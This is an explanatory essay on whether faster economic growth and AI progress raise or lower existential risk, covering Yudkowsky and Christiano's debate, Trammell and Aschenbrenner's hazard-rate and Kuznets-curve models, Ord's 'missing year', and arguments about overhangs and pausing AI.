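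Yudkowsky suggested that the change would probably come from the community of people trying to reason better and do good more effectively, which was growing faster than the economy. The table below shows that the community's effect can be large. The first two rows use Wei Dai's figures. The other three add the invented assumption that the community makes safety work grow by 10 percent a year, or by 15 percent if economic growth adds its full 5 points.

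| Economic growth per year | Growth of safety work per year | Year unfriendly AI arrives | Units of safety work by then (2,000 needed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 100 | 100 |
| 5% | 5% | 36 | 100 |
| 0% | 10% | 100 | More than 2,000, reached in year 53 |
| 5% | 10% | 36 | 350 |
| 5% | 15% | 36 | About 1,430 |

In the table, safety researchers finish in time only if the economy does not grow. With growth, they miss the deadline even in the last row, where the community benefits fully from the richer economy. Another participant in the discussion considered the community's growth the strongest reason to think economic growth harmful, but noted that the argument depends on how much a richer economy speeds up that growth. This participant expected some effect, probably less than proportional, and did not know how to measure it. The table also assumes that the community could keep growing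 by 10 percent a year for half a century, which few movements manage.

### How likely the whole story is

Christiano thought the effect Yudkowsky described depended on too many uncertain claims to be the most important effect of economic growth. He listed five of these claims, gave each a probability of at most one half, and put the chance that all five are true below 1 percent. Yudkowsky replied with his own odds.

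| Claim | Yudkowsky's response |
|---|---|
| The future depends mainly on whether AI is friendly | Odds of 5 to 1 or 10 to 1 in favour |
| AI will come quite soon, and relevant work is under way | Irrelevant, since even 80 years might not be enough |
| Friendliness depends mainly on having a theory of stable goals | Odds of 2 to 1 to 4 to 1, taken together with the next claim |
| The main difficulty of that theory, compared with unfriendly AI, is its serial depth | See the previous claim |
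| A 1 percent boost to the economy this year makes AI work noticeably more parallel | Odds of 10 to 1 or better, given that the future depends on AI |

Yudkowsky's odds multiply to a probability of about 50 to 66 percent for the story. He accused Christiano of an "unpacking fallacy". He argued that anyone can make an event look improbable by breaking one route to it into many steps and leaving out the other routes, and could have done so for the moon landing. A fair comparison would break the opposite claim into steps as well. He found the case that safety research is easier to divide than capabilities research even weaker, so he still thought slower growth was better on balance.

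Christiano denied that this was a fallacy. He replied that growth affects the future in many ways, and that a detailed story about one of them deserves little weight even if nobody can tell an equally detailed story about the others. He also doubted that more people would mean less understanding. If more engineers worked on a dam, he argued, nobody would expect it to be less safe because one of them might happen to find a way to build it before anyone understood it.

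Experiments on probability judgments do not settle this part of the dispute. According to a summary in the discussion under *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, a 1994 paper by Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler found that people judge death from "heart disease, cancer, or other natural causes" more probable than death from natural causes. Their subjects judged a list of alternatives, whereas Yudkowsky and Christiano were arguing about a chain of conditions that must all hold.

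Christiano's low estimate carries over only partly to uniform acceleration. He doubted that a boost to the whole economy in 2013 would affect AI work much, since most of the relevant work probably lay in the future. That doubt doesn't apply to a speed-up of AI research itself, which affects that work by definition. His doubts about whether alignment needs a theory of stable goals, and whether such a theory needs long serial research, still apply in full. Yudkowsky and Wei Dai both said the discussion had made them less sure of their view, though neither gave it up.

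In a later interview, Christiano considered a 20 percent speed-up of both safety and capabilities. *Is AI safety research less parallelizable than AI research?* (2020) quotes his answer that this speed-up would not matter much for alignment. He thought its effect on the long-term future was roughly neutral, and that people could reasonably debate whether it was slightly positive or slightly negative.

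He had also estimated the size of the harm in 2013. He guessed that if Yudkowsky's story were true, a 1 percent increase in productivity lasting one year might make the future 0.002 percent worse. He gave the story a 1 percent chance of being true, so the expected harm was 0.00002 percent, which he called "ridiculously tiny". With Yudkowsky's odds instead, the expected harm would be roughly 0.001 percent.

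Even the smaller figure is much larger than the benefit of reaching the future sooner. A 1 percent boost for one year brings progress forward by about four days. Christiano estimated that a year's delay loses at most one part in ten billion of the future's value, so those four days are worth at most one part in a trillion, about 200,000 times less than the harm. Someone who takes the impersonal view and gives Yudkowsky's story even a 1 percent chance therefore needs some other benefit of speed to outweigh the harm. Christiano thought faster growth would provide one by lowering the cumulative risk of war, and he guessed that this effect alone was several orders of magnitude larger than the harm.

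## The case that it helps by shortening exposure to other dangers

In his 2013 defence of faster growth, Christiano argued that growth speeds up science, manufacturing, teaching, charity and most other things that people do on purpose, but not natural disasters, ageing, disease or changes of mood. Wars, accidents and resource depletion speed up less than deliberate activities, because economic activity drives only some of their causes. Fewer of them should therefore happen before the world reaches any given technological milestone.

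Suppose major wars break out at an average rate of one per century and superhuman AI is 20 years away. The chance of at least one such war before then is 18 percent. If progress doubles in speed and the rate of war stays the same, the chance falls to 10 percent. If faster progress also makes wars 50 percent more frequent, the chance is 14 percent. The benefit disappears only if wars become at least twice as frequent.

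Christiano cared about wars partly because he thought that people trying to win one, or to prevent a social collapse, would be more likely to run an AI system they would otherwise have held back. Yudkowsky doubted that ageing, disease or natural disasters had much bearing on the long-term future, and asked how terrorism could plausibly make AI go wrong. They differed largely because of an older disagreement over whether one project's AI would improve itself so quickly that the state of the wider world would matter little. Yudkowsky expected this, while Christiano gave it a small probability.

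Wars and earthquakes are even less likely to speed up with AI research alone than with overall growth, so this part of Christiano's argument carries over well. Better schools and better government, which he also counted in favour of growth, do not come automatically with faster AI research. The reduction in war also lasts only if superhuman AI makes war less likely. Otherwise, reaching superhuman AI sooner just means that some wars happen after it arrives instead of before.

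### Bostrom's lever

In chapter 14 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagined a lever that changes the pace of large-scale developments, such as those in technology and world politics, but not the pace of individual lives. He argued that someone worried about state risks should use the lever to speed development up, provided humanity has a realistic chance of reaching a later era when those risks are much smaller. Trammell and Aschenbrenner credit him with making this point informally before they put it into equations.

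Bostrom thought the speed of progress affects transition risks mainly by changing how well prepared people are when the transition comes. He judged that state risk, the risk that builds up the longer the world stays in its current condition, is low at present. He thought an existential catastrophe would be very unlikely if technology stood still for ten years, so a ten-year delay would add little risk and might allow much better preparation. According to *Superintelligence 27*, this judgment was a big part of why he did not welcome faster computer hardware.

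The same guide raises the Great Filter as a reason to question the judgment. We see an enormous number of stars but no sign of a civilisation that has spread among them, so something must stop nearly all of them from producing one. The obstacle may lie in the past, for instance if life hardly ever begins. If it lies in the future, hostile AI is a poor candidate, because an AI that had destroyed its makers could itself spread through space and be just as visible. The main danger would then be something else, and getting AI early might help people survive it. But nobody knows whether the obstacle lies ahead. Even if it does, it could be a single fatal discovery, which faster progress would bring sooner.

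### Less time at each level of technology

In their December 2024 working paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner start with a world in which the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology. Each level has dangerous features, such as a widespread ability to engineer pathogens, and protective ones, such as vaccines and disease monitoring. The hazard rate reflects the balance between them. The rate is never zero, and technology keeps rising without limit.

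Because technology passes through each level exactly once, one can find cumulative risk by going through the levels, multiplying the hazard rate at each by the time spent there, and adding up the results. Write A for the level of technology, δ(A) for the hazard rate at that level and Ȧ for the speed at which technology is rising. Cumulative risk is then

X = ∫ δ(A) dt = ∫ δ(A)/Ȧ dA.

The speed appears only in the denominator, so moving faster through any range of levels lowers the total. The table below uses invented figures for a world that becomes perfectly safe after three stages. (Strictly, the model never allows a hazard of zero, but a very small one gives nearly the same result.)

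| Stage of technology | Hazard rate per year | Years at present speed | Risk added at present speed | Risk added at double speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | 0.1% | 50 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| More dangerous | 0.5% | 40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Defences catching up | 0.05% | 100 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Total | | 190 | 0.30 | 0.15 |

Doubling the speed raises the chance of survival from 74 to 86 percent, but people alive at the time might not believe it. Over the first 50 years, the chance of catastrophe is 12 percent in the fast world and 5 percent in the slow one, because the fast world reaches the dangerous stage 25 years earlier. In their January 2025 conference slides, Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an illusion of risky growth. They add that people who care mainly about the short term can still have good reason to slow technology down.

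If the hazard rate never falls towards zero, or falls too slowly, cumulative risk is infinite and catastrophe is eventually certain. A temporary acceleration can't make it more likely. A permanent acceleration may make the hazard rate fall fast enough to keep cumulative risk finite, which would give the world a chance of surviving. Stagnation makes catastrophe certain because it fixes the hazard rate at a positive level forever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the example of a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly risk might be much lower than today, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again, and after enough repetitions one of them would presumably end in disaster.

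Critics of this argument point out that standing still could be attractive if risk is low now and very high in the dangerous stage ahead. At a constant risk of 0.1 percent a year, humanity would last 1,000 years on average. Someone who cares about the next few centuries may prefer that to a gamble on getting through the dangerous stage, but it is almost worthless to someone who cares about the next billion years, because the chance of lasting even 10,000 years at that rate is about 1 in 22,000.

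The calculation also requires everything that affects the hazard rate to speed up together. If institutions lag behind technology, acceleration could increase cumulative risk instead of reducing it. In an example from Trammell and Aschenbrenner, the hazard rate is the product of technology and a second factor, which shrinks as (1 + t)^(−2) because protective policies improve on a fixed timetable. If technology grows as (1 + t)^0.5, cumulative risk is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14 percent. If technology speeds up to (1 + t)^1.5 but the policies don't speed up, cumulative risk is infinite and the chance of survival is zero.

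### Why richer societies may pay for more safety

The simple model gives no reason to expect that later technology will be safer. If technology has made the world more dangerous so far, speeding it up means hoping that the trend will reverse. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore add to the model a planner who decides how much consumption to give up for safety, whether by banning risky processes or by paying for measures such as pandemic detection.

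Consumption is C = A × x, where A is the level of technology and x is the share of potential consumption that people enjoy. The hazard rate is proportional to A^α × x^β. A positive α means better technology is more dangerous if policy stays the same. The paper sets β above α, so a society could reduce the danger by holding consumption steady and spending all further gains on safety.

While people are poor, extra consumption is worth a lot to them, so the planner adopts each risky technology as it arrives and the hazard rate rises. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less and staying alive matters more, so from some date onward the planner gives up a growing share of consumption for safety, and the hazard rate falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after economists' environmental Kuznets curve, in which pollution rises as a country industrialises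 and falls once its people can afford clean air. The curve can appear even if the planner cares little about distant generations.

This does require the value of extra consumption to fall quickly enough as people get richer, at a rate measured by a parameter γ. At γ = 1.5, an extra unit is worth about 35 percent as much to someone twice as rich. If γ is above 1, the benefit of more consumption approaches a ceiling, and the planner eventually buys enough safety to keep cumulative risk finite. If γ is below 1, further consumption stays so attractive that the hazard rate settles at a positive level and catastrophe is certain. If γ is exactly 1, the hazard rate falls, but too slowly to keep cumulative risk finite. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite economic evidence for values above 1.

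Their simulation starts in 1949 and assumes technology grows by 2 percent a year, with γ at 1.5. In the simulation, today's hazard rate is about 0.1 percent a year, an often-cited figure from the economist Nicholas Stern. The rate starts to fall about 25 years from now, and the chance of surviving forever, starting from today, is about 65 percent. A sudden ten-year leap forward removes the risk of the ten years it skips and raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. Permanently doubling the speed of progress would at least halve cumulative risk, raising the chance of survival to about 81 percent or more.

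Faster growth also helps in this model by improving the future people expect. They then have more to lose, so they accept stricter safety measures now, before they are any richer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner emphasise that one benefit of growth here is that it brings severe regulation sooner, and that nothing in their paper supports leaving dangerous technology unregulated.

The simulation illustrates the mechanism but does not estimate the danger, and some of its values were chosen to make the curve easy to see. The mechanism also works very slowly in the simulation. More than nine-tenths of the remaining risk comes after the peak, and the long-run hazard rate falls by only about 0.4 percent a year, so it takes more than 170 years to halve. A reader of Aschenbrenner's first draft, posted as *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* in 2019, objected that the timescales for AI are far shorter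 than those in the model. If superhuman AI arrives within a decade or two, ordinary growth at 2 percent a year will not have made anyone much more willing to pay for safety.

### Competition instead of poverty

Carl Shulman, an existential risk researcher, raised a different objection in the discussion of Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (2019). He argued that fear of falling behind competitors can drive dangerous spending however rich people are. A single planner for the whole world would have no reason to build nuclear arsenals, for example, but some of the richest countries have them, since getting richer doesn't make a government that fears conquest willing to disarm.

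AI companies are in a similar position if each expects its rivals to build a dangerous system whether or not it holds back. The company that takes the risk gets most of the profit, while everyone shares the danger. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models rival companies and finds that giving each one more resources always brings human-level AI sooner, but that the effect on the risk of doom changes direction past a certain point. Consolidating the industry, regulating resources or letting companies make binding promises can improve the outcome in some conditions, but greater wealth doesn't automatically lead to any of these measures.

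*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also says that a lack of coordination could prevent the Kuznets curve from appearing, and it adds a problem specific to AI. If people fix an advanced system's values before they realise that rising consumption increases existential risk, the system may underestimate the danger and never pay for the necessary protection.

The philosopher David Thorstad considers the Kuznets curve the best argument that the present danger is temporary, according to *Summary*, an outline of his paper on existential risk. But he objects that in Aschenbrenner's early model the danger comes from consumption, while the most worrying risks plausibly come from technology. One possible reply is that knowledge does no damage until someone builds something with it, so production may be the right thing to model. Trammell and Aschenbrenner instead changed the model, so that in the 2024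 version the hazard rate depends directly on technology.

That change does not address Shulman's objection, because the newer model still has a single planner who chooses the best policy. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy can reduce or reverse the benefit of speed. They reply that slowing down lowers cumulative risk only if the policy failure is severe and lasts long enough to outweigh the large benefit of growing richer. Shulman argues that competition produces this kind of failure. If he is right, the argument about time spent at each level still holds, but without a planner who buys safety, we have much less reason to expect safer levels later.

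### When the danger comes from the pace itself

The economist Charles Jones has modelled transition risk as a game of Russian roulette in which each new technology is one pull of the trigger. Ten pulls carry the same risk whether they take ten days or ten years, so speeding up the game doesn't change the total risk, though stopping early would reduce it.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner generalise this by making the hazard rate proportional to the pace of progress raised to a power, ζ. Doubling the pace then multiplies the yearly hazard by 2^ζ and halves the time exposed to it, so the total hazard is multiplied by 2^(ζ−1). With ζ = 1 the total stays the same, as in Russian roulette. With ζ = 2 it doubles, and with ζ = 0.5 it falls by about 30 percent.

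Speed looks better here too when a planner chooses safety spending, because people spend more on protection when they face more danger at once. Once safety spending has begun, a brief acceleration lowers risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1). This limit is 5 with the values in the simulation, so acceleration would still help even if the danger rose with the fourth power of the pace. Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn against relying on this result. In their equation, protection covers every experiment at once, as testing sewage for new diseases does, but safety equipment that each laboratory must buy for itself gives no such saving.

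The December 2025 revision puts more weight on finding the safest speed. In its abstract, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and "may easily be high", and that below this rate there is no conflict between prosperity and safety. In a passage that 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes, they explain that the best rate can be finite if transition risk rises more than proportionally with pace, but remains above zero as long as any state risk exists.

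A simple illustration, with invented numbers and no planner, shows why. Suppose the world has to cross a fixed stretch of development at speed k, where 1 is the present speed. Crossing takes 1/k as long, so state risk is S/k. If the yearly transition hazard grows with the square of the pace, the total transition risk is k² × 1/k times its present size, or T·k. Cumulative risk is therefore

S/k + T·k,

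which is smallest when k is the square root of S/T. The table gives the total for two cases with S = 0.1.

| Speed k | Cumulative risk if T = 0.1 | Cumulative risk if T = 0.025 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.2125 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.425 | 0.125 |

With T at 0.1, the present speed is the safest, and doubling it does as much harm as halving it. With T at 0.025, the safest speed is twice the present one, and going four times as fast is no safer than staying at the present speed. If transition risk were only proportional to pace, the second term would be a constant T and faster would always be safer.

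Slowing down reduces risk whenever the world is already moving faster than the safest speed, which in the illustration means whenever T is larger than S. 2PM's essay, written for business readers, concludes that slowing down becomes safer only under extremely narrow conditions. The passage it quotes doesn't support this, because it shows only that the safest speed isn't zero.

### Ord's missing year

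Ord's Forethought essay, *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, seems to conflict with this argument. Ord argues that advancing progress by a year is a gain if humanity's end has a fixed date, but that humanity loses a year if progress itself brings about the end. He compares the loss to skipping an early song on an album that keeps improving, where the listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer.

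He counts the sun burning out, asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions as ends with a fixed date. Progress could bring about nuclear war, the early exhaustion of resources, or a civilisation clogged by its own bureaucracy. He doesn't say which is more likely, and stresses that he isn't arguing that progress is bad. He objects that economists usually assume a never-ending future, in which shifting the curve to the left always reveals more of it.

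Trammell and Aschenbrenner calculate the chance that a catastrophe ever happens, while Ord calculates how much good life humanity gets in total. If an invention would kill everyone as soon as someone made it, and someone was certain to make it, the chance of catastrophe would be 100 percent at any speed. Acceleration would make no difference by the first measure, but by Ord's, humanity would lose a year of good life for every year the invention came sooner. Bostrom drew the same conclusion about his lever, writing that if a fatal step certainly lay ahead, people should slow down so that more generations could live first, but he thought it too pessimistic to be so sure of doom.

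If the hazard rate instead falls towards zero quickly enough, humanity may survive until an event with a fixed date, such as the death of the sun. An advance is then good by both measures.

Most realistic cases lie in between, and the two effects can be weighed against each other. Suppose an advance skips a year with a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe, all years are equally good, and progress will eventually bring about humanity's end. The advance makes that end come a year sooner, but it also saves 0.1 percent of the expected future by removing the skipped year's risk. If people can expect another 10,000 years after that, the advance gains ten years and loses one. If they can expect only 500, it gains half a year, which is less than it loses. The gain and loss are equal at 1,000 years, which is one divided by the yearly risk.

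Ord invited work of this sort, including models in which the timing of humanity's end depends partly on progress and partly on calendar time. He said he would be delighted if someone could show that progress lengthens humanity's future. But he doubted that protection from natural threats would be enough, since there is little natural extinction risk to remove and progress seems to be adding larger risks. Trammell and Aschenbrenner leave natural threats out of their calculations and claim instead that progress helps people escape the dangers that earlier progress created.

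### How much danger faster AI could escape

The natural dangers are very small. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate, co-authored by Ord, that the natural risk of extinction is below one in 870,000 a year. Reaching superhuman AI ten years sooner would therefore reduce the total risk of extinction from natural causes by at most about 0.001 percentage points.

Nuclear war and engineered pandemics matter more. At Stern's figure of 0.1 percent a year, a decade of exposure carries about one percentage point of risk; at 1 percent a year, it carries nearly ten. Developing superhuman AI sooner avoids these dangers only if the AI greatly reduces them and people survive its arrival. AI might instead make pathogens easier to design, and faster progress would then bring forward the period of greatest danger from engineered pandemics.

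Researchers often estimate a far larger risk from AI itself. In the AI Futures Project's worked example, which Gan adopts, the chance of an irreversible loss of control is 75 percent over the 18-month transition to AI that outperforms top experts, equivalent to a cumulative hazard of about 1.39. The effect of acceleration on this risk depends on how much of it builds up month by month.

| Share of the AI risk that builds up month by month | Chance of catastrophe at present speed | Chance at double speed |
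|---|---|---|
| All | 75% | 50% |
| Half | 75% | 65% |
| None | 75% | 75% |

These shares are invented. The table also assumes that going faster doesn't change how much safety researchers know at each level of capability, and that the danger ends with the passage. If the most advanced systems remain risky to run, reaching them sooner also increases the time we are exposed to that risk.

On these assumptions, spending less time with half-safe AI could bring a much larger benefit than avoiding wars or asteroids. The newsletter essay *AI acceleration* similarly argues that if safe AI takes ten steps to develop, taking them in five years instead of twenty exposes people to the risks for less time. This is correct for risks that build up between steps, but going faster doesn't remove the risk of taking each step. The essay ends by suggesting that slowing AI may be the biggest risk of all, which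 would need evidence that most of the danger comes from the time between steps.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner are more cautious about applying their result to AI. They say that someone who wants only to minimise cumulative risk should prefer faster AI if three conditions hold. First, AI must soon speed up technology in general, so that accelerating AI amounts to accelerating everything. Second, the danger must depend mainly on the state of technology, or rise not much more than proportionally with the pace of progress. Third, policymakers must strike the best balance between consumption and safety. They add that the result has no bearing on how strictly to regulate the use of AI or whether to slow down particular parts of its development.

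The middle condition is the hardest to judge for AI. An AI risk of 30 percent would be no reason to slow down if it were the same at every speed, because a slower world would face the same risk later. The case for slowing down depends on the part of the risk that grows with the pace, for instance because people overlook warnings when they are hurried. Suppose superhuman AI is ten years away and other dangers add 0.1 percent a year. Halving the speed of all AI research would add ten years, and so about one percentage point of risk from those dangers. Slowing down would then make the world safer if it lowered the risk of the transition by more than that one point. The reduction would have to be larger if AI systems already in use are also dangerous, because the extra years would add that risk too.

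## Whether faster progress now buys slower progress later

A year of preparation may be worth more when dangerous AI is close than when it is far off, because safety researchers can then experiment on systems similar to it and governments are more attentive. If so, the effect of a speed-up depends on which years it removes. Suppose superhuman AI is ten years away, and each of the first eight years provides one unit of preparation and each of the last two provides two, for a total of 12. Removing an early year leaves 11 units, compared with 10 for a late year. If removing an early year also slowed later progress enough to extend the late period by six months, the total would return to 12 and the speed-up would do no harm.

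Christiano argued along these lines in a February 2023 comment on *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), by the alignment company Conjecture. The piece criticised researchers who justify advancing AI capabilities by saying it helps safety.

### A year lost and half a year regained

In the discussion under *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve*, Christiano wrote that faster AI progress now tends to slow progress later. He thought it plausible that making AI look a year better today would bring dangerous AI forward by only half a year. Progress also depends on increasing investment, improving computers, training new researchers and building products. Better AI speeds these up, but by less than a year, because they also take time. On that estimate, people lose a year now and regain half a year later. If later years are twice as valuable, the gain equals the loss.

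Let r be the fraction of the lost time that people regain, and v the value of a later year compared with a present one. Measured in present years, the net effect of a one-year speed-up is

r × v − 1.

| Fraction regained (r) | v = 1 | v = 2 | v = 4 | v = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.25 | −0.75 | −0.5 | 0 | +1.5 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | +1 | +4 |
| 0.9 | −0.1 | +0.8 | +2.6 | +8 |

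Christiano was unsure of both inputs. He returned to them in mid-2023 in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, which discusses language model agents, programs that use a language model to carry out a task step by step. He again guessed that if improving these agents lost some time, people would later regain half of it, but he was sympathetic to estimates from none to 90%. He thought a later day was worth about twice as much as a present one, and in many cases much more.

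In the February comment, he said most of the safety community's work was at most a tenth as valuable as work done closer to a catastrophe. At v = 10, a speed-up helps if people regain more than a tenth of the lost time. But he thought the average difference was smaller than tenfold, and safety research is only part of what people do with extra time. For policy, he thought one extra day in 2023 was worth much more than two extra days a few years earlier, and he expected the value to double several more times. Two more doublings would make v = 4, so people would need to regain more than a quarter of the lost time for a speed-up to help.

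Christiano thought faster progress had probably switched from good to bad around the time of GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020. He reasoned that if someone had built GPT-3 in 2010, AI might have reached its early-2023 level by 2018. Progress would then have been slower, because researchers would already have found the easy improvements and developers would already have been paying for large training runs. Society would have had longer to respond to the danger, and researchers would have done more good safety work.

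The formula also explains why the effect would change from good to bad. As the danger approaches, a present year becomes nearly as valuable as a later one, so v falls towards 1. The net effect is then negative, because people regain less time than they lose. For example, if the value of a year doubles every three years and people regain half the lost time, a speed-up does good when the regained time comes more than three years after the lost time, and harm when it comes sooner.

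Christiano added that he thought it fairly likely he would later decide he had been wrong about 2023. Really good safety work might turn out to have started only once researchers had systems in which they could study the risks. In that case, safety work in 2023 would have mattered so little that faster progress that year was beneficial. But he also thought faster progress could do significant harm if catastrophically risky AI was very close.

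### How much of this applies to a speed-up of everything

In a footnote to the mid-2023 post, Christiano pointed out that the regained fraction, r, must average zero across all forms of progress, because speeding up everything by a day brings every later milestone forward by exactly a day. A field with little investment can expand easily later, so speeding it up early is partly offset by slower progress later. He thought r was probably above zero for all software progress and for investment specific to machine learning, and well below zero for improvements in the quantity and quality of computing hardware.

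Whether uniform acceleration slows progress later therefore depends on what speeds up. If chips, investment and training all keep pace with research, people regain none of the lost time. If only AI research speeds up, it may soon have to wait for chip factories, and people would then regain some of that time. But the speed-up would also fade, so the acceleration would not be strictly uniform.

The formula also needs a correction, because uniform acceleration brings safety research forward too, so the safety work of the missing year is not lost. In the same 2023 exchange, Christiano guessed that safety research made up about a tenth of everything useful people were doing to reduce AI risk. On that figure, bringing capabilities and safety research forward by a year loses 0.9 of a year's preparation. At v = 2, people would have to regain 45 percent of the lost time instead of 50 percent. The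 correction was larger in earlier years, when there was little useful preparation outside safety research.

A lasting speed-up removes late years as well as early ones. In the ten-year example, doubling the speed of all AI research halves both periods. If safety research supplies a tenth of the 12 units, people keep those 1.2 units and half of the other 10.8, for a total of 6.6. Christiano's case for early speed does not support this kind of acceleration, because it removes some of the most valuable time.

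Christiano used the one-tenth figure to estimate the harm safety researchers do by incidentally advancing capabilities. He assumed that they make up 1 to 10 percent of AI researchers, that they advance capabilities a tenth as much as they would if that were their goal, and that a month's advance in capabilities does ten times as much harm as a month's advance in safety does good. Multiplying these gives a harm equal to 1 to 10 percent of the benefit of safety work. After further corrections, he settled on about 1 percent.

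The lower figure for the share of researchers fits a count by Hobbhahn and Räuker, who found 533 papers on AI safety in 2021 among at least 35,000 on AI. Christiano said many people in the safety community put the second number closer to 100 percent than to 10, which would raise the first estimate to between 10 and 100 percent of the benefit.

### Using up the overhang

Christiano expected faster progress now to slow progress later, mainly because early work uses up an overhang. He compared neglected language model agents to "dry tinder". If developers spend only millions on a cheap way to make AI more capable, spending will jump as soon as its value becomes obvious, and capabilities will jump with it. Doing the work earlier makes the same progress more gradual. A sudden jump is worse for safety because researchers and governments have less time to get used to one generation of systems before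 the next arrives.

He gave computer chips as another example. If AI companies bought every available chip in 2023, they could train bigger models the next year. To grow again, they would have to wait for chipmakers to produce more, and the increase after that would require new factories. Leicht, in *Homeostatic AI Progress*, gives another reason progress might slow. He argues that as AI gains more customers, serving them takes effort away from innovation at the frontier. He considers this the weakest of the three effects he discusses and does not estimate its size.

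Underestimating AI can create an overhang too. OpenAI made ChatGPT using RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. In the discussion under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano said ChatGPT had a large impact because people had badly underestimated language models. He thought they would soon have noticed what language models could do anyway, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4. He estimated that ChatGPT's release had brought advanced AI forward by one to four weeks.

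A critic in the same discussion estimated 8 to 16 weeks. Christiano and the critic roughly agreed that ChatGPT might have added $10 billion to a total AI investment of $200 to $500 billion. But the critic thought this money would go more directly into building highly capable AI than most AI investment does, and that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano said he generally gave more weight to underlying conditions, such as the state of the technology, while the critic thought chance played a larger role. This disagreement affects the regained fraction, because most of the time lost to an early release is regained later only if something similar was about to happen anyway.

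Other technologies offer little evidence that overhangs are common. For *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, the research group AI Impacts searched several hundred graphs for cases in which an outside event stopped a technology, its main input kept improving, and the technology then caught up rapidly. It found no good example. The closest was the land speed record, which stood still during the Second World War and made little progress until 1963. It then rose quickly as drivers began using jet engines, which engineers had developed for aircraft in the meantime. The rapid rise lasted only about two years, and the record did not quite return to its earlier trend. A reply under the article mentioned the United States navy between the world wars as another possible case, but noted that the navies of the other great powers showed nothing similar.

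AI Impacts suggested several reasons why technologies rarely catch up after a ban. Governments seldom lift a ban completely, investors and skilled people leave the field, and the technology's inputs improve more slowly once they lose a major customer. A reader of AI Impacts replied that AI may be different, because most technologies advance through research into the technology itself, while AI progress may depend on computing power, which keeps getting cheaper during a pause. The survey also looks at catching up after a stop, whereas Christiano's claim is about slowing down after a push. Still, if overhangs are rare, there is less reason to expect pushing AI early to prevent a later jump.

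### Capable systems to study

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued in 2023 that pausing AI development would make a catastrophe more likely. One reason she gave was that hardware could keep improving during a pause. The computing power a dollar buys had doubled every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, if a pause on AI software left hardware research alone, developers could buy 16 times as much computing power per dollar after ten years and 256 times as much after twenty. If governments then lifted the pause all at once, AI could improve too suddenly for people to correct its mistakes.

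Her other main reason was that alignment research depends on trial and error. A pause would restrict researchers to experimenting on systems no stronger than GPT-4, which she thought people could already align fairly well. She described the years before GPT-3 as an accidental pause, when alignment researchers had nothing resembling a general intelligence to experiment on. They produced mainly theory, much of which she considered useless or misleading. Within a few years of GPT-3's release, researchers had turned language models into helpful assistants and begun using AI systems to criticise each other's answers.

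Belrose also thought alignment and capabilities were almost inseparable, since many of the same methods advance both. If she was right, differential technological development is hardly possible within AI, and people can only choose how fast both kinds of research go. But her argument gives uniform acceleration limited support, because a faster pace leaves researchers less time with each system. She thought almost all the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI came from sudden jumps in capability.

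One critic replied that supporters of a pause wanted it to continue until governments had agreed on lasting regulation, which could prevent the jump she feared. They did not want every limit removed at once when the pause ended. Hobbhahn and Räuker thought it was already rather dangerous to build stronger systems in order to test safety methods on them. They compared this to gain-of-function research, in which biologists make a pathogen more dangerous in order to study it.

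### Conjecture's reply

Conjecture argued that using up an overhang is hard to distinguish from advancing capabilities. Its example was chain-of-thought prompting, or getting a language model to write out its reasoning step by step. Conjecture said players of the text game AI Dungeon had known the trick for some years before it spread, and that this delay had greatly slowed progress. Christiano replied that the delay had almost no effect, because people had found the trick independently several times within two months of GPT-3's release and it spread once models were good enough to benefit.

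Conjecture argued that AI could have taken a different path. It agreed with Christiano that faster progress had once been harmless and later became harmful, but dated the change to GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, or to a similar event that made large language models the dominant approach. Without GPT-2 and GPT-3, it argued, researchers might have settled on an approach that is easier to make safe, such as dividing a problem among small specialised networks. On this view, early acceleration can do harm that extra time later cannot make up for, because it influences which kind of AI people build.

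Conjecture wanted a far higher standard of evidence for speeding up AI than for caution. The case for acceleration had to be overwhelming, not just plausible, because nobody knows which capabilities are safe in which models and companies have strong financial incentives to find arguments for advancing AI. Any one group can also go ahead without the others' agreement, so the most optimistic group may end up deciding for everyone.

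Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, doubted that companies' incentives had much influence on safety researchers. In his experience, researchers felt more social pressure to avoid capabilities work than to do it. Christiano agreed that people worried about existential risk should generally want AI to arrive more slowly and smoothly, but he thought Conjecture needed numbers because the size of each effect mattered.

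Shah also criticised Conjecture's main illustration, a graph in which a small early gain on an exponential curve brings dangerous AI much closer. He pointed out that the "small" gain equalled between a third and a half of the time left. Exponential growth does not magnify an early gain measured in time. If capabilities double every year, a sudden 10 percent improvement brings every later milestone forward by about 50 days, whether it happens early or late. In any model where the pace depends only on the level already reached, an advance of one year stays an advance of one year, so r is zero.

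People can regain time only if something outside this loop, such as the building of chip factories, stays on its own schedule. An early gain grows over time only if it speeds up some outside process by more than a year. Conjecture's reply to Shah suggests how this could happen. If a discovery attracts an extra $2 billion of investment and that money grows by 20 percent a year, it will reach about $12 billion after ten years. That would make r negative. Christiano knew of this momentum argument, but thought that both theory and the previous ten years of AI progress suggested the opposite.

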